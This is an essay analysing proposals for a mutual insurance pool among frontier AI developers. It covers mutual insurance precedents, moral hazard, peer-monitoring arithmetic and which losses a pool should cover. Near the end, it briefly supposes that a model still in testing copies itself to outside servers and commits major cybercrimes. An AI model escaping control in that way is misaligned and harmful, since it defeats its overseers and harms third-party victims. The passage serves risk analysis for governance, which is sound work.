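# Mutual insurance pools and peer monitoring among frontier AI developers

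## How a mutual insurer works, and why one is proposed for AI developers

A mutual insurer belongs to the businesses it insures. They share its losses, keep any money left over and choose its board. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire mutual in Philadelphia in 1752. According to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, it paid for burnt houses and also got people to build in brick. Shipowners have run mutuals, usually called clubs, since the 1850s, and American nuclear operators and doctors have run theirs since the 1970s.

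Since 2024 several authors have proposed a mutual insurer for frontier AI developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In most versions this mutual ("the pool") would pay for rare and very large harms that a member's models cause to other people. Its backers argue that it would also give developers a reason to care how carefully their rivals work, because each would have to help pay for the others' accidents.

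### One loss, start to finish

Suppose ten shipowners of equal size each pay the club a $2 million premium in January, so the club starts the year with $20 million. In March one member's ship hits a pier, and its owner owes the port $9 million. The owner pays the first $1 million, called the retention, and claims the other $8 million from the club. Smaller claims cost the club another $7 million over the year, and staff and offices cost $2 million. The $3 million surplus left in December belongs to the members, and the club can return it, take it off next year's premiums or keep it for a worse year.

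Suppose the ship had hit an oil terminal and the bill had come to $30 million. The club's share is $29 million, which brings its spending for the year to $38 million and leaves it $18 million short. It therefore demands another $1.8 million from each of the ten owners on top of the premium, which is known as a call. An owner whose ships had no accidents has now paid $3.8 million for the year, nearly double the January figure.

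In general, if n equal members share a loss L above a retention r, each pays (L − r)/n, and the one that caused the accident also pays r. Here, each bystander pays $2.9 million and the owner at fault pays $3.9 million. The bystanders therefore have a reason to watch how the others sail, which is peer monitoring. But the owner at fault would have owed $30 million without insurance, so that owner now has less reason to be careful. This is moral hazard, and all insurance creates some of it. The main question in judging a pool is whether the peer monitoring makes up for the moral hazard.

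Real clubs charge riskier members more, and they buy reinsurance, which is insurance against an insurer's own largest losses.

If investors own the insurer, the same $18 million shortfall comes out of the shareholders' capital. The other nine shipowners owe nothing extra, though their premiums may rise next year, so they have little reason to ask who was on the bridge. The insurer does have a reason to ask, but if it spends money teaching its customers to be safer, a competitor can win them with a lower price. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the research and reports that scholars agree mutuals tend to prevent losses better. Members know each other's business, can put pressure on each other, and keep the savings when claims fall. Trout also notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective private regulators involve mutuals. This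 is suggestive, but those cases are all successes, and few people write about mutuals that had no effect.

A pure captive is an insurance company that a single firm owns and that insures only that firm. The $30 million then moves from one of the shipowner's pockets to another. Big companies like captives because they are cheap to run, share little information with outsiders and can buy reinsurance directly. Google and Microsoft already have them, and Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, describes captives spreading as cover for the physical risks of data centres. A captive gives nobody outside the firm any stake in its safety. (A "group captive", which has several owners, is a different animal, and some authors use that name for the AI mutual itself.)

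Another form often discussed is the joint underwriting association, a pool of commercial insurers that regulators approve or order the creation of to cover a risk the market will not. The insurers share the losses, and the firms they insure are only customers.

### Three families of clubs

The shipowners' clubs are the oldest of the models that the AI proposals draw on. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, traces them to the British Merchant Shipping Act of 1854, which left shipowners liable for injured crew and passengers and for damage to other people's property. Marine insurers did not want these risks, so owners formed the first club in 1855. Now called protection and indemnity clubs, they cover what a shipowner owes to others for injuries, pollution, wrecks and lost cargo. Twelve clubs belong to the International Group, and together they cover more than 90 percent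 of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Shipowners sit on each club's board, while professional managers assess risks and handle claims. The twelve clubs also share their largest claims, so a shipowner may help pay for an accident in a club it never joined. Some moral hazard remains because a careless owner pays only a fraction of the bill, although Afroze describes the arrangement as free of moral hazard because everyone pays.

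The US nuclear industry divides insurance and peer inspection among three bodies, which people often confuse. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is a commercial pool, not a mutual, and covers operators' liability to the public. Insurers at first refused to cover reactors and formed the pool only under government pressure. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators created the other two bodies. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year to inspect each other's plants and spread good practice, but it provides no insurance. In 1980 they added a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), because the accident had left the plant's owner buying replacement electricity without insurance for it. The companies that run America's ninety-odd commercial reactors belong to both INPO and NEIL. Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and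 Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that NEIL requires its members to join INPO.

NEIL is an imperfect model for the proposed AI pool because it mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of outages, whereas the pool would cover harm to third parties. The shipowners' clubs are a closer match. ANI, which is not a mutual, also does serious prevention work. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and sets premiums partly on the inspectors' findings. Its specialisation in one industry and lack of a competitor for some of its cover may explain as much of the nuclear record as ownership does.

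Doctors' mutuals date from the American malpractice crisis of the mid-1970s. Commercial insurers raised malpractice premiums steeply or stopped selling coverage, and in several states doctors and their medical societies responded by founding their own insurers. New York's Medical Liability Mutual opened in 1975 and The Doctors Company, in California, in 1976. A large company has thousands of individual physicians as members, so n in the formula above is very large and no doctor loses much from a colleague's mistake. Medical Liability Mutual stopped being a mutual in 2018, when Berkshire Hathaway bought it. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) counts malpractice insurance among the precedents for AI, but it is the weakest of the three precedents for peer monitoring among five or six giant companies.

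### The problem among AI developers

Commercial insurers are now backing away from AI, as they once did from ships' liabilities, nuclear reactors and surgeons. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that this could slow the technology. Afroze reports that W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, added an "absolute" exclusion to several of its product lines for any claim that involves AI, and that AIG and Great American soon followed. Existing policies almost certainly don't cover AI catastrophes anyway, because they have standard exclusions for war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout (2025) reports from conversations with insurers that a few might cover a developer for a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. Trout expects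 that no insurer would sell coverage much above $500 million.

A gap in the market gives developers a reason to want insurance, but it doesn't show that insurance would make anyone safer. The proposals base that claim on five weaknesses in developers' current incentives.

AI developers may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages they could owe. A company worth $5 billion would go bankrupt whether its model did $5 billion of damage or $500 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent the larger loss than the smaller one. How well this describes the AI industry depends on the size of the disaster. Trout's 2025 article uses a damages figure of $20 billion, roughly the most cover any company can buy commercially, and finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it while many of the start-ups plausibly could not.

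That finding uses company finances from mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $2 billion. The start-ups were growing fast but still losing money, and Trout expects them to end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites the costs of larger disasters, including $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic in the United States. All the developers together could not pay the second sum. A pool can only help with losses that are too large for one member to pay but not too large for the whole group.

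Trout's 2024 paper put judgment-proofness first among the reasons for compulsory insurance, but the 2025 article gives it less weight, partly because of a thought experiment. Trout's intuition is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

On this account, the race drives developers instead. They expect whoever gets ahead to win most of an enormous market, and while one developer uses computing power for safety, a rival can use its own to get ahead. Friedman compares this to a prisoner's dilemma: all of them might prefer to slow down, but none trusts the others to do the same. Trout distinguishes everyday failures from catastrophes, which matters for what a pool should cover. Competition already deals with everyday failures, because a chatbot that makes things up loses customers, but developers don't lose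 customers over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. As evidence of neglect, Trout points to news reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, or running them after release, and to a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence is consistent with the account but doesn't measure how much the race reduces care. Even crudely priced insurance could affect the race, since a premium that rises with the scale of a developer's operations makes rapid expansion more expensive for all developers at once.

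Developers also have less reason to fund safety research when rivals can benefit from it. A developer that finds a better way to keep a model under control pays for all the work, but its competitors can copy the result. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) compares this to fireproofing. A fireproof house also protects the houses next door, but its owner gets no credit for that, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. A mutual of AI developers would similarly benefit from research that made all its members safer, so it could fund work that no member would pay for alone.

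An accident can also hurt companies that did not cause it. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the public turned against nuclear power in general, and an AI disaster on that scale would probably hurt every developer. Developers share this risk even without a pool, but each would rather leave the expense of preventing it to the others. A mutual's calls on its members to cover losses would turn this vague common interest into a sum of money that each member could anticipate.

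Trout adds that young companies with confident founders tend to dismiss unlikely disasters, and that the developer most eager to press ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurance is supposed to correct this by bringing in experienced people who aren't competing to build AI. That makes sense for an ordinary insurer but less sense for a mutual, which the competing developers own. Trout replies that no single member would control the board. This protects the pool against one reckless developer, but not against a danger that all the members underestimate.

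### Who has proposed what

The proposals differ considerably in who would belong and which losses members would share, and in some the mutual is only a minor part.

Trout's 2024 paper mainly proposes strict liability for the worst AI accidents, which means developers would pay whether or not they had been careless. Under negligence, the usual rule, they pay only if they were careless. The law would also cap the amount, let victims claim only from the developer, and make insurance compulsory. Trout mentions a mutual only briefly, as one way to stop a monopoly insurer from overcharging.

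Stetler's plan, from April 2025, has three tiers: compulsory private insurance, an industry-run risk pool, and federal reinsurance. The pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the government would cover catastrophic ones. Trout wants a mutual for nearly the opposite purpose.

Friedman starts from a legal rule called shared residual liability. If one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for it, the other developers must cover the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them is. Friedman expects them to respond by forming mutuals to protect themselves, as many of the largest American law firms have done despite competing for the same clients. The rule would make developers share losses whether or not they formed a mutual, and the mutual would be a way to manage those losses.

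The first full case for a developers' mutual is Trout's article of December 2025. Under its proposal, developers would have to insure against a narrow set of catastrophes, and cover from pure captives would not count towards the requirement. If the industry did not form a mutual, the government would push commercial insurers into a joint underwriting association, which would charge higher premiums. Trout's January 2026 essay makes the same case in plain language.

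Afroze's paper, for a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, borrows most directly from the shipowners' model. But each of its pools would cover a whole sector (finance, health care or human resources) and include both the companies that sell AI systems there and the organisations that use them. An employer whose AI makes more than 10,000 hiring decisions a year would have to join. Such a pool would have many more members than one limited to frontier AI developers, so each member would have less at stake in the others' conduct.

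In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues included the developers' mutual in a longer plan for AI insurance, alongside catastrophe bonds (which pass some of the risk to investors), new liability rules and a government backstop. They do not expect traditional insurers to supply most of the money.

The most recent proposal, and the most direct about enforcement, is *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026), published in Lawfare on 22 September. Trout, Kvist and Dattani argue that a mutual would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool safety research, because the developers' own money would be at stake. They think ordinary lawsuits can't do this because courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement that lawyers draft, without any expert inquiry into what went wrong.

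A week earlier, OpenAI had said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body, reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves. That authority writes rules and punishes members who break them, but it does not make them pay for one another's losses. The planned body is therefore closer to the nuclear industry's INPO than to NEIL, the kind of mutual insurer the Lawfare article proposes.

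Several of these authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Kvist and Dattani founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and provides dedicated AI cover. Kvist, its chief executive, used to work at Anthropic. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, but says that the research for the 2025 article was finished before Trout joined and that AIUC did not pay for it. The July 2026 report has four AIUC authors, others from the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, and one each from OpenAI and Anthropic, though only Trout takes responsibility for all of its claims. A mutual would need standards, audits and risk models, which AIUC provides, but it might also take business from AIUC's insurance side.

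A bigger worry is that few people wrote this literature. Trout wrote or co-wrote every work here in which a developers' mutual for catastrophes is the preferred form of insurance. Friedman, then a law student with a summer fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI, comes closest to offering independent support, but only predicts that developers would form a mutual in response to a new law.

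## Whether sharing losses gives rivals a reason to watch one another

The proposals for an AI pool rely on peer monitoring to outweigh moral hazard. Simple arithmetic shows how large each effect is. It also shows that monitoring outweighs moral hazard only if members can see how careful the others are and have some way to make a careless member change.

### Four labs and one precaution

Suppose that four AI developers ("labs") have $50 billion each. Every year each lab has a 0.5 percent chance of causing an accident that costs other people $120 billion. A lab can cut its chance to 0.3 percent with a precaution that costs $120 million a year. (Ignore for now the small chance of two accidents in the same year.)

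The precaution lowers the annual chance of a $120 billion loss by 0.2 percentage points, so on average it saves society 0.002 × $120 billion = $240 million a year, twice its $120 million cost. But the lab is judgment-proof for losses beyond the $50 billion it has, so the precaution saves it only 0.002 × $50 billion = $100 million a year. The lab skips the precaution because that is less than the cost.

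If the four labs form a pool and split every loss equally, each pays $30 billion after an accident. The precaution is then worth only $60 million to the lab that would have to take it, so pooling makes a bad incentive worse. The other three labs, which used to gain nothing from the precaution, now gain $60 million each. Together the four labs now receive the full $240 million benefit, but $180 million of it goes to labs that don't make the decision.

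If nobody watches, sharing losses is worse than having no pool. If a cheaper precaution had the same effect for $90 million a year, a lab on its own would buy it to save $100 million, but a lab in an unmonitored pool would not, because it would share the savings with the other members.

Suppose that checking whether a lab takes the precaution costs $80 million a year. No single rival would pay that to save $60 million, but if all four labs split the cost, each pays only $20 million. If all four must take the precaution and be inspected, each spends $120 million on its own precaution and $80 million on its share of the four inspections. Each saves $60 million from every lab's lower risk, including its own, for a total of $240 million, and so comes out $40 million a year ahead.

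All four labs therefore gain from a rule that binds them all. Good intentions are not enough, because each lab would save $120 million and lose only $60 million by quietly skipping the precaution while the others took it.

The result depends heavily on the size of the accident. The table gives the yearly value, in millions of dollars, of the same 0.2-point cut in risk.

| Cost of the accident | To society | To a lab on its own | To that lab in the pool | To the other three | To the whole pool |
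|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 80 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| $120 billion | 240 | 100 | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| $2 trillion | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 400 |

A lab can pay for a $40 billion accident by itself, so it already has the full incentive to prevent one. Pooling that loss creates moral hazard, which monitoring can at best undo, and the inspections cost money. Likewise, a company as rich as Alphabet could pay for a $120 billion accident alone and already values the precaution at $240 million. In an equal pool, it would value the precaution at only $60 million.

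A $2 trillion accident wipes out all four labs, and the pool pays a tenth of the damage. The pool creates no moral hazard here, because the lab at fault loses everything with or without it. It also gives the other three labs a stake in preventing the accident, so the pool would pay up to $400 million for the cut in risk, while a lab on its own would pay at most $100 million. But the cut is worth $4 billion to society, and the pool would still refuse a precaution that cost $1 billion. No amount of peer monitoring would change that, because the members' money would run out long before the damage was covered. For losses of this kind, Faure and Nieuwesteeg (2018), in *The Law and Economics of Cyber Risk Pooling*, suggest a cap on what the pool pays.

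A cap on payouts weakens the incentive to monitor. If the pool paid at most $20 billion, each of the other three labs would lose $5 billion in an accident, and the precaution would be worth $30 million to them together. That is less than the $80 million cost of an inspection, so members of a pool with modest cover may watch one another very little.

Under Friedman's rule of shared residual liability, the lab at fault instead pays its whole $50 billion first, and the other three divide the remaining $70 billion. Its own incentive to take care stays at $100 million, so the rule adds no moral hazard, and the others gain a combined incentive of $140 million. But the lab goes bankrupt. Friedman worries that its staff and technology might then end up with a less scrupulous owner, and considers making the others pay earlier. Friedman adds that any moral hazard this creates could be useful, since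 labs that expect recklessness from a rival have more reason to stop it. This does strengthen their motive, but they may not be able to act on it.

### What members can see and enforce

Arnott and Stiglitz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions*, studied people who hold ordinary insurance and also help cover each other's losses. An insurer that can't see how careful its customers are will usually leave them with part of each loss so that they stay careful. If friends then cover that part, they remove the incentive. Arnott and Stiglitz found that this help crowds out ordinary insurance and does harm when the friends know no more than the insurer does, but does good when they can observe each other's effort perfectly.

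Engineers at frontier AI developers know what a serious safety test looks like and could ask questions that a general insurer wouldn't think of. But the developers also compete, so a lab has more reason to hide its unreleased models and failed tests from its rivals than from an insurer. Rivals may therefore see less of a lab's work than an insurer would, despite their expertise.

Bengt Holmström's 1982 paper *Moral Hazard in Teams* explains why it would be difficult for the pool to rely on money alone, without inspection. If team members divide exactly what they produce, and nobody can observe who worked hard, they can't all have the full reward for their own effort, because the shares only add up to one. The same is true of losses. For each of the four labs to have the full reason to prevent a $120 billion accident, each would have to pay $120 billion when one happened. The total would be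 $480 billion, with the surplus going to somebody outside the group, and the labs don't have that much money. Unlike in Holmström's teams, people can often work out whose model caused an accident, but the pool still can't collect more from that lab than the lab owns, so it has to check how careful the labs are before anything goes wrong.

In Faure and Nieuwesteeg's design for a pool against hacking losses, members or a hired firm would do this kind of checking by scanning each member's network continuously and auditing its systems at intervals. Members would also keep detailed logs so that, after an attack, the pool could check whether the victim had met the required standard and refuse to pay if it hadn't. Even so, Faure and Nieuwesteeg would rather pool risks that depend little on members' own care, such as attacks that seem to hit banks at random, because members can't free-ride on those.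 Supporters of an AI pool, by contrast, want to pool the losses that developers can do most to prevent, because the pool is meant to encourage prevention, but these are also the losses where moral hazard does the most damage.

Mutuals also form for reasons unrelated to monitoring. *Mutually Assured Protection Among Large U.S. Law Firms* (Baker and Swedloff 2017) reviews the explanations. Bruce Smith and Michael Stutzer (1995) used evidence from insurance history to compare how mutuals and investor-owned insurers deal with moral hazard. Henry Hansmann (1985) instead attributed mutuals in property and liability insurance mainly to insurers' inability to tell good customers from bad ones, risks that hit a whole industry at once, and price regulation. He attributed mutuals in life insurance to customers' need for a promise that would hold for decades. So a mutual's existence doesn't show that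 its members monitor each other.

### Pooling when nobody can state the odds

The 0.5 percent in the example is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. An insurer that sells $120 billion of cover still has to set a price. If the yearly chance of an accident is 0.05 percent, the average loss is $60 million a year; at 5 percent, it is $6 billion. Insurers who are this unsure charge extra or decline to offer cover.

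The Swedish economist Göran Skogh argued in 1999 that a mutual can avoid this problem because its members can divide a loss after it happens, so they don't need to price it beforehand (explained in Faure and Porrini, 2017, *Göran Skogh on Risk Sharing and Environmental Policy*). They only need to accept that they all face the same risk. If a lab on its own has a chance p of losing L, a lab in a pool of four has a chance of roughly 4p of losing L/4. The average loss is pL in both cases, whatever p is, but the pool member is much less likely to suffer a ruinous one. *The Diversification Theorem Restated* (Skogh and Wu, 2005) shows that equal members can gain in this way even when the odds are unknowable, and even when some of them fear losses more than others do.

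Skogh and Wu illustrate this with a story about two shipowners who have similar ships, crews, cargoes and routes, and who agree to split the loss if either ship sinks. They admit other owners of similar quality and give each a number of shares, so that an owner with a more valuable ship can join too. Later the members start paying in advance and adopt safety rules. As they learn which ships are riskier, they adjust the shares so that the owners of safer ships don't leave. The story is a parable, but it fits the way the shipowners' clubs developed fairly well.

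Ordinary insurers can sometimes estimate risks despite missing data, though. Trout points out in a January 2026 essay that nuclear insurers in the 1970s, with very little experience, expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years.

For AI developers, unequal risk is a harder problem than the lack of data. If one of the four labs has a 1 percent chance of an accident instead of 0.5 percent, each of the others pays an extra $150 million a year on average. They can charge that lab more, but then they have to agree on how much riskier it is. That takes less information than estimating the true odds, but there is no accepted way to compare AI developers' risks.

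Two pools, OIL and OCIL, offered offshore oil companies cover of up to $300 million. Large companies such as BP and Shell told researchers that the pools didn't distinguish enough between good and bad risks, and that joining would make them guarantors for smaller companies. Faure and Nieuwesteeg give the example of a good risk that contributes $30,000 and a bad one that contributes $60,000, a difference too small to change how anyone drills. With $120 billion of cover, a lab without the precaution should contribute $240 million a year more than a lab with it, but the pool could charge that difference only if it could tell which labs had taken the precaution.

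European nuclear operators haven't pooled their liability to the public either. Faure and Porrini attribute this to differences between national safety rules, which make the safer operators afraid of paying for less safe ones. They conclude that governments can help pools form by making some safety rules compulsory, since every member then knows that the others meet a minimum standard. On this view, regulation and a pool would support each other.

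Skogh's bargain also assumes that without the pool each member would bear its whole loss, which a judgment-proof lab wouldn't. On its own, a lab in the example expects to pay 0.5 percent of $50 billion, or $250 million a year. In the pool it expects to pay a quarter of everyone's accidents, or $600 million a year. The extra $350 million from each lab goes to victims who would otherwise have received nothing. With the binding rule in force, a member's yearly costs, including precautions and inspections, fall to $560 million, which is still more than twice the cost of staying out. A lab might still join because it would rather lose $30 billion than go bankrupt, but it pays more on average, so labs may need legal pressure to join.

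### Few members, similar models and a race

Members of a small pool have more reason to watch one another. In a pool of four, an accident at one member costs each of the others $30 billion, and a rival's precaution is worth $60 million to each of them. In a pool of 100, those figures fall to $1.2 billion and $2.4 million, so each member would probably leave the watching to others. Faure and Nieuwesteeg report that pools that work in practice have between 10 and 30 members. They base this mainly on Dutch "bread funds", in which self-employed people support members who fall ill, and on the shipowners' clubs, though there the figure seems to fit the number of clubs better than the number of owners in each. Members of a bread fund meet regularly and check up on each other. The funds' costs are low, but Faure and Nieuwesteeg can't tell whether this is because members check up on each other or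 because healthier people join.

Four labs are few enough to watch each other, but they would have too few accidents to learn much from claims. If each had a 0.5 percent chance of an accident per year, the four together would have about one every 50 years, or one every 83 years with the precaution. A board could not tell from claims whether the inspections were working, so the pool would have to learn from near misses, which members have strong reasons to hide.

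Free-riding on the cost of inspection is easier to deal with. The pool can pay inspectors out of premiums, so no single rival has to find $80 million. Peer monitoring would in practice mean monitoring by inspectors whom the peers employ. But someone on the board still has to insist on a harsh report about a fellow member, and that person's company would get a quarter of the benefit and most of the resentment.

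Similarity among members both helps and hurts a pool, as Faure and Nieuwesteeg stress. Members understand each other's systems, so inspection is cheaper, but the same weakness can hit them all. AI developers train similar models in similar ways, and a trick that gets dangerous instructions out of one model may well work on the others. If one flaw caused an accident at all four labs in the same year, the bill would be $480 billion, but the pool would have only $200 billion. Each lab would be in the same position as if it had never joined.

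If only one lab had fixed the flaw, the other three labs' accidents would cost $360 billion, and the pool would take the careful lab's $50 billion as well. Outside the pool, it would have kept that money. For this kind of accident, a lab in the pool gains nothing from being the only careful one. But if one lab discovers a flaw, the others probably have it too, so a quick warning is worth a lot, and a pool would give the discoverer a financial reason to send one.

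A single accident could also reduce what every member is able to pay. Much of a lab's wealth is the value investors put on its future, and a disaster at a rival could lower that value too. If the accident halved each lab's value to $25 billion just as the calls fell due, the pool could raise only $100 billion towards the $120 billion bill, and doing so would ruin three companies that did nothing wrong. Their investors would surely fight the calls in court.

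One partial remedy is to make members prove in advance that they can pay, as a European agreement on offshore oil pollution does. But a high share price is least reliable as proof after an accident. Setting cash aside is safer, though it ties up money that a lab would rather spend on computing power.

The same fall in value means that the labs already have some interest in each other's safety. Without a pool, each bystander in this version loses $25 billion when a rival has an accident, so the rival's precaution is worth $50 million to the bystander. The pool raises this to $100 million, which is a useful increase, but supporters should credit the pool with only the additional $50 million.

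Competition between developers weakens their reason to watch one another. If one lab's accident sends customers worth $10 billion to a rival, the rival's net loss falls from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its financial interest in preventing the accident falls from $60 million a year to $40 million. If the customers are worth $30 billion, the rival has no financial interest in preventing it. A gain that large is plausible in a market that Trout thinks could quickly reach hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars. A public backlash against all AI would increase the rival's loss, and I don't think anyone can say which effect would be larger.

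Delay is probably the more practical problem, because rivals don't need an accident to profit from it. Suppose the pool considers holding back one lab's new model for three months. This would cost the lab $500 million and reduce the expected damage by $240 million, so it isn't worth doing. But the other three labs would gain $180 million from the lower risk and could also win some of the delayed lab's customers, so they might well vote for it. Pool members can therefore care too little about a rival's accidents and too much about slowing it down. Applying the same rule to everyone helps, because each lab is then bound by what it votes for. It helps less if the rule covers only the most capable model, because only one lab has that. Even when competitors give a sincere warning, the lab that receives it has reason to doubt their motives.

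### Competing law firms that insure one another

Fierce competition evidently doesn't rule out peer monitoring. Friedman cites as a precedent the mutuals that cover law firms' malpractice claims, and nearly half of the 200 largest American firms belong to one. Baker and Swedloff interviewed 53 lawyers, brokers, insurers and others in this secretive business. They found that member firms show their rivals their finances, strategic plans, management structure and possible malpractice liabilities, and contribute capital and senior partners' time.

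About thirty firms founded the largest of these mutuals, the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society (ALAS), in 1979, after commercial cover had become scarce. According to ALAS's *Our Story*, it now has more than 220 firms with nearly 80,000 lawyers. It charges every firm the same price per lawyer for the same cover, so a firm with a bad record doesn't pay more. It relies instead on selecting good firms and on a partner in each firm who is responsible for preventing losses.

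The mutual closest in size to an AI pool is MPC, founded by San Francisco law firms in the early 1980s. It has nine members and audits them every year. One of Baker and Swedloff's interviewees described the auditors walking the corridors, picking out lawyers and asking whether they had read the manual. An executive at a commercial insurer said that MPC had extremely good results and that its members credited peer review, because they could ask each other questions that no firm would answer for an insurer. The executive thought this works when there are about ten firms whose partners belong to the same social club. Both accounts come from outsiders, and neither includes claims figures.

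Members also stay even when they could save money by leaving. Another executive estimated that firms with a spotless ten-year record paid 30 to 35 percent less on the commercial market than they would at ALAS. The lawyers said they stayed mainly because they wanted an insurer that would still be there in a crisis. This loyalty keeps low-risk firms in the pool, which the offshore oil pools never managed to do.

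But sharing losses didn't always lead to monitoring. In the mid-1980s, about fifteen firms set up PLUG to supply one layer of cover that they couldn't buy. It offered none of the loss prevention that the other mutuals did, and it stopped writing policies once commercial insurers returned. The firms expected it to be temporary, so they had little reason to work on improving one another's practices. AI developers might treat a pool the same way if they formed it only because insurers had turned them away.

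The sums are also tiny compared with the losses from an AI catastrophe. ALAS's *Key Attributes of Our Mutual Company* gives its highest limit as $100 million per claim. Split among 220 firms, that is less than half a million dollars each, even before reinsurance reduces it. In 1993 the New York firms' mutual, BAR, carried only 10 percent of its members' first $20 million of cover, and commercial insurers carried the rest. Money alone can hardly explain why these firms accept so much inspection. Long acquaintance, professional pride and regular claims to learn from probably matter as much, and AI developers would start with less of all three.

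Malpractice claims are also mostly separate events. One firm's mistake on a merger doesn't drive away its rivals' clients or lead Congress to consider banning the work. And a firm can show a competitor its accounts and strategy without giving away its lawyers' skill, whereas details of how a lab trained its best model could save a rival months of work. An AI pool would need to learn enough to judge the danger while keeping those details from the other members, which the law firms have never had to do on that scale.

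The lawyers also liked their mutuals because firms accept rules more readily from an insurer they own, since it protects their professional independence from outsiders. Baker and Swedloff consider this their most original finding. It may explain why partners answer an auditor's questions honestly. But a group of companies would also want this protection if its main aim were to keep outsiders away.

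## Deciding which losses to pool and how to divide them

A developers' pool has to decide which losses its members will share and how much of each loss the member that caused it will bear. Sharing a loss that one lab could have paid alone makes that lab less careful, but leaving nearly all of the loss with one lab gives its rivals little reason to watch it.

### What the existing clubs cover

Shipowners insure the ship itself outside their club, and usually buy separate cover for war.

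A club won't normally cover a liability that an owner owes only because of a contract, unless the club approved the contract. Without that rule, an owner could attract customers by promising generous compensation and leave the other members to pay it. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. A pool of AI developers that covered such promises would be subsidising one member's sales.

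The clubs also have a "pay to be paid" rule, under which the owner compensates the victim first and the club then reimburses the owner. If the owner is bankrupt and can't pay, the club may owe nothing. Britain's highest court upheld this rule in 1990 against cargo owners seeking to recover from the clubs of two insolvent shipowners. Treaties now let victims of oil spills and some other accidents claim directly from the insurer. An AI pool should let all victims claim directly, because otherwise its money would be unavailable to them just when a failed lab couldn't pay.

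NEIL, the nuclear operators' mutual, pays up to about $2.75 billion for damage to a member's own site, and the money goes first to making the reactor safe and cleaning up. It also pays members weekly during a long shutdown, and it can call on them for up to ten times their annual premium. Proposals for an AI mutual often cite NEIL, and Trout's 2025 article names it as the model. However, harm to the public from a reactor falls under a separate scheme that Congress created in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

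Trout notes that moral hazard is usually worse when insurance covers harm to strangers, because people who insure their own property still suffer when they lose it. An operator insured by NEIL still loses its reactor in a meltdown, but a lab whose model helps someone attack a power grid may lose only money. An AI pool would therefore face a harder incentive problem than NEIL's members did.

The AI equivalent of NEIL's outage cover would pay a lab for income lost while a dangerous model was off the market. This might be worth adding because it would make withdrawing a model cheaper for the lab, but it would not compensate victims.

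Doctors' mutuals cover patients' claims up to fairly low limits, commonly $1 million per claim. They also have a useful way, described below, of dealing with harm that comes to light years later.

### A broad policy or a narrow one

Trout compares two kinds of compulsory AI insurance. In the first, many developers and the businesses that use their models each carry about $100 million of cover against a wide range of harms. Trout expects many insurers to compete for this business. They would keep prices down to win customers, wait for claims to reveal the real risk and spread their attention over many small policies. They would also exclude catastrophes wherever the rules allowed.

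In the second, only the few frontier developers have to insure, and only against a short list of catastrophes, with limits of $2 billion or more. The policy could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear causes, or breakdowns that spread through widely used AI agents. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of a handful of customers has to study the danger beforehand instead of waiting for claims data. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million already get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

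Research on pollution insurance gives the narrow policy some support. In the studies that Trout reviews, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms less careful and at best helped a little. Insurance against large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm. These studies cover different industries and countries, though, so something other than the size of the accidents may explain the difference.

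The narrow policy also leaves out most of the accidents that competition already discourages. In one of Trout's examples, a coding agent takes down a customer's main platform by introducing a bug, and the lab would probably lose that customer. In another, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The victims of those crimes never bought anything from the lab, so they can't take their business elsewhere. A pool should prioritize covering this second kind of accident.

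Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which Sellers reports was not fully covered by insurance, is a borderline case. It is far larger than the catastrophe cover that insurers seem willing to sell, but Anthropic could pay it. If four labs had split it equally, three rivals would have paid about $1.1 billion between them for one company's choice of training data, and every member would have had less reason to respect copyright. A pool should not cover losses like this, even when they are large by insurers' standards.

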